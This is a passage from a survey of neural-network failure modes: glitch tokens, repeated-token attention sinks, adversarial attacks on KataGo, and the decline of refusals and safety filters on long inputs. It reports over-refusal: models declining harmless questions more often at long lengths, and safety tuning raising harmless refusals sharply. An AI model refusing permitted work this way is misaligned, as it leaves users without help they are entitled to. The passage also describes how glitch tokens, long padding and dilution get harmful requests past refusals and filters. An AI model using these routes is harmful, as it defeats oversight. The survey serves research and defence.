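Short rows aren't a reliable sign in every model. Wu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *GlitchMiner*, use the model's uncertainty instead. They ask the model to repeat a token $t$, and calculate the entropy of its prediction at the point where the token should come:

$$H(t) = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v.$$

Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. To avoid calculating it for the whole vocabulary, the search starts from one token, uses gradients to estimate the entropy of its 32 nearest neighbours in the embedding table, and tests the eight with the highest estimates. It then moves to the one with the highest actual entropy and repeats. A token counts as faulty only if the model fails to repeat it with each of three prompts.

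They tested ten models from 2023 and 2024 and flagged 2,000 tokens in each. The table shows how many of these were really faulty in four of the models, and the average across all ten.

| Model | Flagged by Land and Bartolo's indicator | Flagged by entropy search |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1,893 | 1,839 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 935 | 1,164 |
| Llama-2-7B | 186 | 532 |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 130 | 302 |
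| Average of ten models | 886 | 980 |

Flagging tokens from the weights identifies faulty ones almost perfectly in Qwen2.5. In Llama-2, however, fewer than one in ten flagged tokens was faulty, and the entropy search found at least 346 faulty tokens that had not been flagged.

Wu and colleagues don't report how many faulty tokens their own search missed, but the results for Llama-3.1-8B suggest that it missed many. The first thousand tokens it flagged included 568 faulty ones and the second thousand included 596, so the rate hadn't fallen. The weight-based method found 664 in its first thousand and 271 in its second. This would make sense if Llama-3.1 has a limited number of untrained tokens, which the weight-based method finds early, and many more that fail for other reasons.

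Some faulty tokens aren't rare. In *Glitch Tokens in Large Language Models*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) searched three real-world datasets totaling more than 700 million tokens and found that tokens that failed their tests made up over 2 percent of the text. Tokens almost absent from training text are unlikely to be that common elsewhere.

### Models released in 2026

In *GlitchPatch*, Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models, six of them from 2026, instead of using an indicator to select suspicious ones. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. A token that passed all three tests might still fail with other prompts. The table shows the results for four of the 2026 models and an older one, as percentages of the vocabulary. The last column gives the share that still failed at least one test after a repair described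 below.

| Model | Fails to repeat | Fails any of the three tests | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 6.8 | 11.9 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3 | 13.8 | 1.5 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 9.0 | 18.4 | 3.6 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 7.9 | 13.2 | 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 9.1 | 17.2 | 2.6 |

The problem therefore persists, but these percentages overstate how many tokens are untrained. A token counts as a "glitch" even if the model only miscounts a letter or completes a fragment such as "rastructure" to a whole word. Depending on the model, 15 to 29 percent of the faulty tokens failed only the counting test.

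The two Llama-3.1 models in the study have the same vocabulary, so comparing them gives a rough check of how much the failures depend on the tokens themselves. The 70-billion-parameter model failed at least one test on 28 percent fewer tokens than the 8-billion-parameter model, but the number of tokens it failed to repeat was only 14 percent lower. Spelling and counting seem to improve with the model's general ability, while repetition seems to depend more on the token's embedding.

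The evidence is weaker for closed models. Tang and colleagues cite forum posts about odd behaviour in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5. Such posts can show that a problem occurs, but not how many tokens it affects or whether rarity causes it.

### Repairing a token

Tang and colleagues tried to repair faulty tokens by deleting the last merge rule for each one, so that the tokenizer would give the model smaller pieces instead. In Qwen3.8-27B this fixed 41 percent of the faulty tokens but broke 6.5 percent of the normal ones. For example, deleting the rule for "rastructure" also stops the tokenizer from forming "Infrastructure". So overall, the share of faulty tokens rose from 11.9 to 12.7 percent.

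GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer and the model unchanged and swaps tokens in between:

1. For each faulty token, it lists the ways to write the same string with normal tokens, and ranks them by how reliably the model handles the pieces.
2. It tests up to eight of them with a range of prompts and picks the one that repairs the most failures at the least cost.
3. It confirms the choice with new prompts and stores it in a table.
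4. When the faulty token turns up in a user's text, it substitutes the stored sequence.

This fixed an average of 85 percent of the faulty tokens. It can't break a normal token in the same test because it never replaces normal tokens. The choice of pieces matters, since splitting every faulty token into single characters or bytes fixed only about half of them. Some tokens have no alternative spelling, including 5 percent of the faulty ones in Qwen3.8-27B. Developers have to rebuild the table whenever they change the model, which takes up to about two hours on eight A100 processors.

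Other methods change the model itself:

- Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *GlitchProber*, correct its internal activations while it runs.
- GlitchEdit, from an earlier study by Tang's group, mixes the faulty embedding with those of normal tokens nearby.
- Fan, Li and Li (2026), in *GlitchCleaner*, add small extra weights that switch on only for faulty tokens.

In Tang and colleagues' comparison, these methods fixed 25, 58 and 71 percent. Fan and colleagues had reported 87 percent for their own method, so repair rates seem to depend on the models and tests used.

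The repairs also help to locate the fault. When asked about "fortawesome", one model described a game about building forts. When the name was written with a space, which split it into different tokens, the model correctly described a library of icons. The knowledge was in the model, but the original token didn't retrieve it. Mixing in neighbouring embeddings repairs more than half of the faulty tokens, which also suggests that the fault in those tokens lies in the embedding.

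### Harm from glitch tokens

Faulty tokens usually do harm by making a model misread a product name, a database field or a program variable. Tang and colleagues tested five models on exact copying, code completion and questions about named things. Average accuracy on inputs with faulty tokens was 45 percent, and the repair raised it to 68 percent.

Glitch tokens can also weaken the safeguards of both open and commercial models, as Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026) showed in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* and reported to nine providers. In the GlitchPatch tests on harmful requests, repairing the tokens reduced the share of unsafe answers from 23.4 to 6.1 percent. The requests were worded the same before and after the repair, so the difference comes from how the tokenizer had divided the text.

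### How a model marks the first token

Even a word as common as "the", whose embedding is thoroughly trained, almost never appears a thousand times in a row in ordinary text. Several models from 2022 to 2024 failed when asked to keep repeating a word. LLaMA-1, for example, went from repeating "poem" to writing a passage about the industrialization of the United States. Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, traced these failures to the way models treat the first token of a text.

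In many language models, the first token receives far more attention than its content warrants. Researchers call this token an *attention sink*. A head's attention weights have to add up to one, even when no token is relevant to that head. A common explanation is that the first token takes up this spare attention while adding almost nothing to the output. Earlier work found that sinks matter for fluent text.

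To use the first token in this way, the model has to recognize it. This isn't trivial with rotary encoding, which gives attention only relative distances. Yona and colleagues found the following circuit in LLaMA-2:

1. Heads in the first attention layer prefer to attend to any token other than the one that is collecting information. The first token has nothing before it, so it can attend only to itself. This puts its internal state in a region that is clearly separate from the states of later tokens.
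2. In the second layer, two neurons respond to this mark and add very large values to the first token's state.
3. Heads in later layers give high attention to the token with the very large state.

When the researchers set the output of these two neurons to zero, the first token's state lost its unusual size. LLaMA-1, Llama 3 and a Mistral model have similar neurons in an early layer. However, only LLaMA-2 showed the first attention layer behaviour described in step 1, so the other models must detect the first token somewhat differently.

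### Why repetition triggers the marker

The circuit identifies the start of the text indirectly, by detecting a token that has only itself to attend to. A token surrounded by copies of itself is in nearly the same situation.

Suppose that a text starts with $k$ ordinary tokens and continues with $n$ copies of one word. Rotary encoding changes only queries and keys, so in the first layer all copies have the same value vector $v$. If no two attention scores differ by more than $s$, the weight $w$ that the last copy gives to the ordinary tokens is at most

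$$w \le \frac{k\,e^{s}}{k\,e^{s} + n}.$$

The rest of the weight, $1-w$, goes to copies of $v$. With five ordinary tokens and $s = 2$, the limit on $w$ is 42 percent after 50 copies but less than 4 percent after 1,000. The head's output therefore approaches $v$, the same output it produces when the repeated token stands alone. This is another form of attention dilution, in which the copies reduce the attention given to the text before them.

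Yona and colleagues prove that in the limit of infinitely many copies, the whole network can't distinguish the last copy from the same word on its own. In practice, about 450 repetitions were enough to produce false sinks in LLaMA-1, 1,000 in LLaMA-2, 1,200 in Mistral-7B and 4,000 in Llama 3. The same neurons that produce the first token's very large state then produced very large states for the repeated tokens, and later layers gave those tokens the attention that normally goes to the sink.

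To fix this, the researchers measured the activity of one of these neurons at the second token, where it is normally low, and set the neuron to that same level at every later token. Only the first token could then become a sink through that neuron. In their examples, LLaMA-1 then kept repeating the word correctly, but they give no success rate. They also checked for side effects on five standard benchmarks in three models. Scores changed by between −1.8 and +1.0 points, and Mistral's fell slightly on all five.

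### An empty entry and a misplaced marker

A token that never appeared in training is a case of a missing mechanism, although only one part of the network is missing. The rest runs as usual on a vector that carries no information about the string, so the wrong answers are arbitrary. ChatGPT at first repeated the token "Smartstocks" as "Followers", then as "406" a couple of weeks later, as OpenAI kept changing the model. The GPT-3 model sometimes gave different answers to the same prompt, even at a setting that should always produce the same one. Rumbelow and Watkins guess that several answers were almost equally likely, so tiny rounding errors determined which one appeared.

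The breakdown on repeated tokens happens because the model applies to the copies a mechanism that normally handles the first token. The same neurons mark the first token in ordinary text and the copies in a long run, and switching them off removes both effects. The internal error is predictable, since the copies' states become more like that of a first token as the number of copies grows. The text the model writes afterwards is much harder to predict. Repeating some words, including "dust", didn't produce attention sinks in LLaMA-2 at all, and Yona and colleagues can't fully explain why.

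Inspecting the embeddings would not reveal this second fault, because every row involved may be well trained. Extra training data would also probably help less than it does with an unused token, whose embedding can be trained on enough text containing that token. Examples of long runs could teach a model to tolerate more copies, but the proof applies to any weights in a transformer of this kind, so long enough runs would still confuse it. Training may be good enough if it raises the limit beyond the longest input the model accepts.

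In 2023, Nasr and colleagues found that this breakdown could make ChatGPT stop following its instructions and output text memorized from its training data, which is a risk to privacy. It is still unclear how false sinks lead to the release of memorized text. Filtering out repetitive requests isn't a complete defence, since Yona and colleagues found that some inputs without exact repetition activate the same neurons. They tested only models from 2023 and 2024, so their results don't show how common the fault is in current models.

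## Circular groups of stones in Go programs

An opponent can steer a game towards positions that a program handles badly, so a weakness that ordinary games almost never reveal can decide every game. In 2022, researchers found such a weakness in KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo beats the best human players, but it misjudges large groups of stones that form a ring.

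### Groups, liberties and rings

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a 19 by 19 grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a *group*, and the empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. When a player fills the last liberty of an opposing group, the whole group comes off the board. A group that surrounds two separate empty points is normally safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

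Most groups branch like a tree, but a *circular group* links back to itself and encloses other stones, usually an opposing group. Small rings, such as the stones around a single empty point, are very common and cause Go programs no trouble. The programs have trouble with large rings that the opponent has also surrounded from outside. People find these positions easy because the owner of the ring can usually save it by capturing the stones inside.

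### Why self-play seldom produces them

KataGo learns by playing against itself. Its network receives a board position and outputs a probability for each possible next move and an estimate of who will win. A *tree search* then tries promising continuations and uses the network to evaluate the resulting positions. Each continuation it tries is called a *visit*, and more visits make the program stronger. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities match the moves the search preferred, and its estimate matches the result of the game.

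Most training positions arise when two copies of the same program play moves they rate highly. To capture a large ring, a player has to leave stones in a position that looks lost, give up much of the board and surround the ring slowly over many moves. This strategy loses against a competent opponent, so the copies are unlikely to play it.

David Wu, who created KataGo, estimated that large rings that aren't already safe for other reasons occur in less than 0.1 percent of games. He gave this figure in a comment on the post *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, pointing out that a notable case comes up only every few years in top professional play. He didn't count such rings in KataGo's own games.

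### A weak player that beats KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program only to beat KataGo. Such a program is called an *adversarial policy*, or adversary. It can only make legal moves, but its developers could run KataGo's network on any position they liked. The training worked like this:

1. The adversary starts with random weights and plays against a fixed copy of KataGo.
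2. When its search reaches a point where KataGo would move, it takes the move from KataGo's network instead of its own.
3. It trains only on its own moves, so it learns to exploit KataGo, not to imitate it.
4. Once it wins often enough, it faces a later version of KataGo, or one that searches more.

The first adversary won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead. A hand-written rule against early passing stopped this attack completely. Wang and colleagues then repeated the training against KataGo with this rule added, and the new adversary learned to capture circular groups. Training the new adversary took about 14 percent of the computation used to train KataGo.

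The ring adversary won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo playing without search. Against the original KataGo, it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games at 4,096 visits per move, where KataGo is much stronger than any human. It won 82 percent of 50 games at a million visits and 72 percent of 50 games at 10 million, where KataGo takes more than an hour per move even on high-end consumer hardware.

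For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent. The estimate often dropped sharply only one move before the capture, when KataGo could no longer save the ring.

More search does help. In eight of ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move at 1,600 visits, it preferred a winning move at 500,000. But after further training against stronger opponents, the adversary set its traps earlier, and the decisive mistake came about eight moves before the capture instead of six. In five positions from games the adversary had won against KataGo at a million visits, KataGo still chose a losing move at a billion. The search uses the network to choose which continuations to examine, so if the network rates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to examine moves that defend it.

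The adversary otherwise plays badly. It lost to a novice on the research team and ranked at about beginner level on a public Go server, so its wins come from a specific fault in KataGo, not from better play. Scientific American quoted David Wu as saying that strong Go programs are "superhuman on average" but not in the worst cases.

### People and other programs

People can win in the same way. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, studied the adversary's games and then beat KataGo without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program then on the public server, which used KataGo but was not connected to the team. He even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. The team's summary, *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), notes that such positions are rare in human games but a simple strategy reliably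 produces them.

The weakness also exists in other programs. Without further training, the adversary won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat these programs, and the adversary chose its moves as if it were facing KataGo. Pelrine beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, and other people used circular groups to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. Since developers trained these programs separately, an unlucky seed can't explain the fault, although it could for some of the sorting networks.

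### Activity at layer 26

Wang and colleagues compared pairs of nearly identical positions to find out where KataGo goes wrong. In one pair, changing the colour of a single stone broke the ring but left the best moves, the liberties and the safety of every group unchanged. KataGo's evaluation still changed greatly.

The network has about 40 main layers, and each layer examined here has 256 *channels*, which are grids with one number for every point on the board. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the whole board between the circular and the non-circular position, with no comparable difference in earlier layers. The same channels also differed noticeably in a second pair of positions and, less strongly, in a third pair where the ring was safe. They did not differ unusually in a control pair, where the ring was broken in both positions.

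These channels also differed between the original network and a later version trained on circular positions. When both versions were given the same circular position, the difference in their activity was much like the change produced by breaking the ring.

This links the channels to rings but doesn't show that they cause the error. KataGo evaluates the two positions in a pair very differently, so some channels must differ by the time it produces its output, and these may only reflect an earlier mistake. Wang and colleagues caution that the channels may not be the root cause, since the original and later networks already begin to diverge at around layer 21. They examined only a few positions and didn't alter the channels. Activation patching between the two positions, as in the addition models, would test whether the channels cause the error.

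### Counting the same liberties twice

David Wu has proposed a more specific explanation. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, which means that most of its steps pass information only between neighbouring points. The easiest way for it to count a group's liberties may be to pass a running total from stone to stone. Suppose that stone $i$ has $\ell_i$ liberties that touch no other stone, and that every total starts at zero. The total passed in one direction is then

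$$m_i(t+1) = \ell_i + m_{i-1}(t).$$

On a straight line of stones, the total number of liberties counted stops growing once it includes every stone up to that point, but on a ring it keeps growing because the count goes around again. If the ring has $N$ stones and $L$ liberties, the total is $L$ after $N$ steps and $kL$ after $kN$ steps. A ring of 20 stones with 4 liberties therefore appears to have 8 liberties after 40 steps, so a group in danger looks safe.

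To avoid this, the network would have to keep track of which liberties it had already counted, which is harder to learn. In ordinary games both methods nearly always give the same answer, so the training data barely distinguishes them, just as photos with a red corner pixel couldn't distinguish the two rules for cats and dogs.

The best evidence for this account is that breaking the ring removes the error. David Wu reports this for many positions, even when the stones inside remained surrounded. He is over 70 percent confident that the account is broadly right.

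There are reasons to doubt the details, though. KataGo's developers had already seen it misjudge liberties in large groups, so they calculate liberty counts with ordinary code and give them to the network as input. The network may still need its own count to judge what will happen several moves later, but it doesn't have to work out the current one. Wang and colleagues also found that KataGo can misjudge a ring with one stone missing, which shouldn't happen if the network keeps a simple running total that stops at the gap. Nobody has found the proposed calculation in the network. In the forum thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, Robert Jasiek objected that claims about what the programs had learned were guesses about a black box.

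The errors are confident, predictable and similar across programs, which suggests a misapplied mechanism, whether or not it counts liberties in this way.

### Defences that stopped only known attacks

*Adversarial training* adds examples of an attack to a program's training data. In December 2022, KataGo's developers began starting 0.08 percent of its self-play games from circular positions. David Wu had selected these positions by hand and added contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. The share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47 percent of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still by capturing rings.

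In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence and two others. The table shows the results for adversaries that used rings, including the two earlier results from Wang and colleagues. Each adversary was trained, or further trained, against the network in its row.

| Network attacked | Defence | Adversary's wins at 4,096 visits | Wins with more search |
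|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022 | none | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 5 months of circular positions | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 1 year of circular positions | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 1.4 years, with newer attacks added | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | repeated training against new adversaries | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
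| Vision transformer | different architecture | – | 78% at 65,536 |

The rise in adversaries' win rates against KataGo from 2023 to 2024 doesn't mean that it became easier to beat, because the adversaries differed in strategy and amount of training. The adversary that won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version nearly always built the same shape inside the ring. After KataGo's developers added this adversary's positions to the training data, it won only 3 percent of games at 4,096 visits against the May 2024 version. A new adversary then won 75 percent of games against that version with a larger, oblong ring. Pelrine copied the larger ring and beat the December 2023 version at 4,096 visits on his third attempt.

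KataGo has at least one weakness besides rings. Another adversary won 91 percent of games against the December 2023 version at 512 visits by getting it to give away two stones where the rules prevented it from recapturing. This attack was much less effective when KataGo searched more.

In the repeated training, Tseng and colleagues alternated between improving KataGo and improving the adversary. KataGo played 18 percent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. With enough search, it soon won more than 95 percent of games against each adversary. It also continued to beat the earlier ones, so forgetting old attacks was not why the defence failed. Each new adversary used another variation, with the ring in a different place or a different group inside it. A person would see these variations as much the same, and the same defence works against all of them.

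The repeated training made KataGo harder to attack at high visit counts. Two adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained separately won 81 and 91 percent of games against the final version at 512 visits, but only 4 and 5 percent at 4,096.

The last defence replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, which divides the board into small squares and uses attention to pass information directly between any two of them. It learned from its own self-play and reached roughly the level of top professionals. Without further training, the original adversary won 2.5 percent of games against it at 512 visits, and a retrained version won 78 percent at 65,536. On an 11-by-11 board, the transformer estimated White's chance of winning at 79.9 percent in a circular position that Black was winning. Changing one stone to break the ring lowered the estimate to 1.7 percent, which was about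 right.

*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested a network that combines convolutions with attention. The network played openings from 24 games with circular groups, each 30 times, against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues describe it as more robust than a comparable convolutional network but still vulnerable.

The latest KataGo version in these tests is from May 2024. Training has continued since then, and KataGo now supports transformers, so the win rates may not apply to the current program.

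### Too rare, or too hard to compute

One explanation for the weakness is that self-play seldom produced large circular groups in danger of capture, so training never corrected the network's evaluation of them. The other is that these networks can't easily learn to evaluate circular groups, even with plenty of examples.

The transformer isn't limited to passing information between neighbouring points, but it developed the same weakness. This counts against the narrowest version of the second explanation, in which that limit causes the weakness. The transformer's training also relied on self-play, so its failure fits the rarity explanation, but a rule for rings could still be harder to learn than a rule for branching groups in both kinds of network.

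Enriched training data appears to have helped with long carries in addition problems, but adding examples of rings helped KataGo only with the shapes that were added. In the repeated training, rings appeared in a large share of games and KataGo still lost to new ones, so a general shortage of rings can't explain the remaining errors.

However, the many added examples had little variety. Each adversary built much the same ring in every game, so other rings may have remained nearly as rare as before. The nine rounds also added only about 2 percent to the network's training steps, which may be too few to replace a method it had used for years. The failure of the added examples shows that the network doesn't readily generalize from a few kinds of ring to all of them, but it might learn to with more varied examples.

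The two explanations probably work together. Rarity would explain why KataGo didn't learn to judge rings at first, and the difficulty of a general rule would explain why it later learned them shape by shape. David Wu's account combines the two, since he thinks the correct method wasn't worth learning while rings were so rare.

His main evidence that circular positions were rare is that predictions for many of them changed dramatically within two months of the added training. He concluded that such positions must previously have made up much less than a few tenths of a percent of the training data. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the added positions were also better chosen than those that arise by chance, which could explain some of the change.

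Counting the rings in KataGo's games from before December 2022 would provide much better evidence. KataGo's training site offers self-play data for download, and Tseng and colleagues used some of it. A program could search these games for large groups that enclose opposing stones and aren't already safe, and record their size, shape, liberties and whether the opponent captured them. The captures matter most, because games in which a ring survives don't correct the network's overestimate of its safety.

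Even if large rings are rare, the training data could include many positions from games that contain them. The June 2022 network trained on about 2.9 billion positions. If 0.1 percent of games contained a large ring and contributed a proportional share of positions, about 2.9 million positions came from those games, though many would be near-duplicates or come from before the ring formed. A few hundred captured rings would support the rarity explanation, while hundreds of thousands in many different shapes would suggest that the network had enough examples and still couldn't learn from them.

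To separate the explanations, the same search would have to count non-circular groups that had similar sizes and numbers of liberties and that the opponent captured as rarely as the circular ones. This would also provide the matched comparison that the three-part test requires. If the June 2022 network misjudged both kinds of group about equally often, rarity would be enough to explain the weakness, but if it misjudged the circular groups far more often, the problem would be the loop itself.

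## Refusals and safety filters on long inputs

KataGo may have misjudged large rings because they were rare in training or because loops are hard to evaluate. A similar question arises when a language model receives a harmful request in a long text. Developers train models to refuse such requests, but if most of their examples are short, the model has little training in refusing on long inputs, even if it has processed many long documents for other purposes. Harmful requests and long inputs are then each familiar, but the combination is rare, as when GPT-2 was given an ordinary sentence at position 101.

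Developers rarely publish the safety-training data behind commercial models, so there is little direct evidence of its length. Indirect evidence suggests that the examples are short. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of its safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, 2026) lists 17 public safety benchmarks whose prompts average between 8 and 182 words. One of these, BeaverTails, also serves as training data, and its prompts average 13 words.

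Developers may also prepare long examples and safety examples separately. Cohere built Command A's long fine-tuning examples from synthetic questions and answers about documents, and *Command A* (2025) treats safety training as a separate topic. Refusal tests can also use short inputs. xAI's *Grok 4.20 model card* (2026) describes one made up of single requests.

### Three explanations

Even if safety examples are short, a failure on a long input could have other causes. The model may perform worse in general on long inputs, or the surrounding text may dilute the harmful passage. These explanations lead to different predictions.

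| Explanation | What should happen | Control that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few long safety examples | Refusals change at lengths where the model still does ordinary tasks well | Train on the same safety examples with and without long text |
| General loss of ability | Harmless tasks fail at the same lengths | Give the model matching harmless tasks |
| Dilution | Errors depend on the harmful passage's share of the text | Keep the length fixed and change the share |

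The explanations can overlap. Dilution is one way for a model to lose general ability, and training on long safety examples might teach a model to resist dilution.

### Agents with up to 200,000 tokens of padding

In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) tested agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by calling tools such as a web search. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful and harmless tasks with simulated tools. They chose the easiest versions of the tasks, which give step-by-step instructions and name the first tool to use, so that a lack of ability would be less of an obstacle.

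They then added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding before or after the task. The padding was random tokens, fiction, articles related to the type of task, or descriptions of other tasks. The table shows the results for random tokens placed after the task.

| Model | Context window | Score on harmless tasks | Refusals of harmful tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 1M | fell from 80% to 40% | rose from about 5% to 40% |
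| Grok 4 Fast | 2M | fell to zero | fell from about 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 128K | fell by about 10 points | fell slightly, then jumped near the limit |
| GPT-5 | 400K | stable, tested only up to 10K | high throughout, tested up to 150K |

The paper is inconsistent about how far Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell. The abstract puts the rate at about 10 percent at 200,000 tokens, but the results section describes a drop by half, which would leave it at about 40 percent.

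Both models with context windows of a million tokens or more did much worse by about 100,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast's score collapsed between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens on both harmless and harmful tasks, so a general loss of ability explains much of what happened on very long inputs. But Grok 4 Fast began refusing less often after only 5,000 tokens. This suggests that something more specific to refusals was also going wrong, although easy tasks might not reveal a small loss of ability.

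The position and type of padding also affected performance. In both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast, performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task, which kept the instructions close to the point where the model began to act. Hadeliya and colleagues suggest that this may be because long distances are rare in training. GPT-4.1-nano did best with fiction as padding, followed by related articles, random tokens and other tasks. Padding made of other tasks probably did the most harm because the model had to work out which instructions to follow.

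The researchers accessed the models through outside services, some of which may apply their own safety filters. Those filters could therefore have caused some of the changes in refusals.

### When more refusals don't mean more safety

GPT-4.1-nano refused more harmful tasks on long inputs and completed only about a third as much of them as it did on shorter inputs. Its score on harmless tasks also halved, so it was becoming less useful overall rather than simply safer. At 800,000 tokens, its refusal rate had come back down while its abilities continued to decline.

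A refusal rate for harmful requests means little without the rate for similar harmless requests at the same length. A model that refuses 40 percent of both isn't distinguishing between them. Its refusals may come from errors in processing the input, and they could disappear when a user rewords the request or shortens the text.

Newer models also decline harmless questions more often on long inputs. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models a fictional reference work and asked questions that contained a false premise. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 0 percent of them at 2,000 tokens, 70 percent at 64,000 and 90 percent at 128,000. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rate rose from 15 percent at 2,000 tokens to 79 percent at 512,000. Refusal training is an unlikely cause because the questions weren't harmful. An automated judge might have counted the same non-answers to harmful questions as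 safe behaviour.

Many of the refusals began at lengths where these models could still find facts. At 64,000 tokens, all five recalled 98 to 100 percent of the facts they were asked about. A model that retrieves facts well at a given length therefore may not handle other kinds of questions normally at that length.

Extra safety training can also increase refusals of harmless requests. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compared a 7-billion-parameter model with two safety-tuned versions of it. The original model refused 1.6 percent of a set of harmless prompts, while the tuned versions refused 36 and 41 percent. Both tuned versions were still unreliable at refusing requests whose harmful aim they had to infer.

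The timing of an agent's refusal also matters, because an agent that gathers private information and then refuses to send it may already have done some of the damage. In the study by Hadeliya and colleagues, a small share of refusals came after the agent had called at least one tool. Longer inputs increased that share, especially for Grok 4 Fast.

### A relevant document can matter more than length

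Two separate projects, both called *LongSafety*, studied unsafe answers to requests that come with documents. In one, Lu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) collected 1,543 web texts averaging 5,424 words and paired each with a request that could lead to an unsafe answer. They tested 16 models on the requests with and without the documents.

All 16 models answered safely less often when given the documents. The share of safe answers fell from 90 to 78 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 74 to 40 percent for GPT-4o, and from 74 to 13 percent for Llama-3.1-8B.

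Part of the drop comes from the scoring. When the prompt included a document, Lu and colleagues put the request before it in one trial and after it in another, and counted a case as safe only if both answers were safe. If the document had no effect and the two answers were independent, a model that was safe 90 percent of the time would score 0.90², or 81 percent. This scoring rule could account for most of Claude 3.5 Haiku's decline. The same calculation gives 55 percent for Llama-3.1-8B, far above its actual score of 13 percent.

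Two further experiments on four models tested the effects of content and length:

- In the first, the researchers paired each request with random words, an unrelated document or the original document, all of the same length. Answers were least safe with the original document.
- In the second, they shortened the documents but kept the most relevant paragraphs. The Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less safe with only 500 words of text, but hardly changed after that.

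Length wasn't the main problem for the GPT-4o models, since 500 words is not a long input. A relevant document may give the model harmful material to work from, or make a request look like an ordinary task such as summarizing. Safety training may also include few requests that come with a document of any length, which would be a separate gap in the training data from a lack of long inputs.

### Safety filters and the harmful passage

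Many AI services also use a *safety filter*, a separate model that reads a user's prompt or another model's answer and labels it safe or unsafe. Chen and colleagues tested how well such filters find a harmful passage in a long, otherwise harmless text.

They took passages labelled safe or unsafe from the 17 benchmarks and surrounded them with text from Wikipedia. The total length ranged from 256 to 32,768 words, and they placed the passage at the start, at the end or at one of three points in between. They tested 15 filters on 30,400 such texts, counting strict and loose settings of the same model separately. The table shows the percentage of unsafe texts that five of the filters detected.

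| Filter | 256 words | 1,024 | 4,096 | 16,384 | 32,768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 84 | 82 | 81 | 79 | 69 |
| PolyGuard-7B | 92 | 89 | 87 | 74 | 50 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66 | 38 | 26 | 16 | 15 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86 | 76 | 14 | 2 | 0.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41 | 22 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

Across all 15 filters, detection of unsafe texts fell by an average of 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest texts, while the share of safe texts correctly passed fell by only 1.3 points. Most filters therefore became more likely to answer "safe" as texts got longer. A few also produced output in the wrong format, which the researchers counted as errors. WildGuard did this on 40 percent of the longest texts.

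Filters detected harmful passages best near the start and end of a text. In prompts, the detection rate at the two ends was on average 7 percentage points higher than in the middle at 256 words, and 31 points higher at 16,384 words. At 32,768 words, however, the rate at the end of prompts fell from 55 to 31 percent. In model answers, detection was best at the start at every length.

The kind of surrounding text made less difference. Detection was 2 to 4 points higher when the Wikipedia text was on a related subject, perhaps because the subject made the filter more sensitive to possible harm. Detection also fell with length when conversations, program code or Chinese text replaced the English articles.

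### Separating length from dilution

To test the effect of dilution, Chen and colleagues filled the whole text with copies of the unsafe passage, so the text grew longer without any harmless material being added. As it grew from 256 to 32,768 words, average detection fell from 85 to 67 percent, compared with a fall from 76 to 25 percent in the Wikipedia text. This suggests that dilution causes most of the loss and that length has a smaller effect of its own.

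The control is imperfect because each copy gives the filter another chance to detect the harm, which could hide some of the effect of length. Long repetition is also unusual and can itself cause problems, as it did when repeated tokens triggered the marker for the start of a text.

Measurements inside six of the filters support the dilution explanation. The share of attention the filters gave the unsafe passage when making their decision fell by a factor of three to five from the shortest Wikipedia texts to the longest. The longest texts were 128 times as long as the shortest, so the filters still attended to the passage far more than they would have by chance. The difference between their scores for "unsafe" and "safe" also shrank, and sometimes changed sign.

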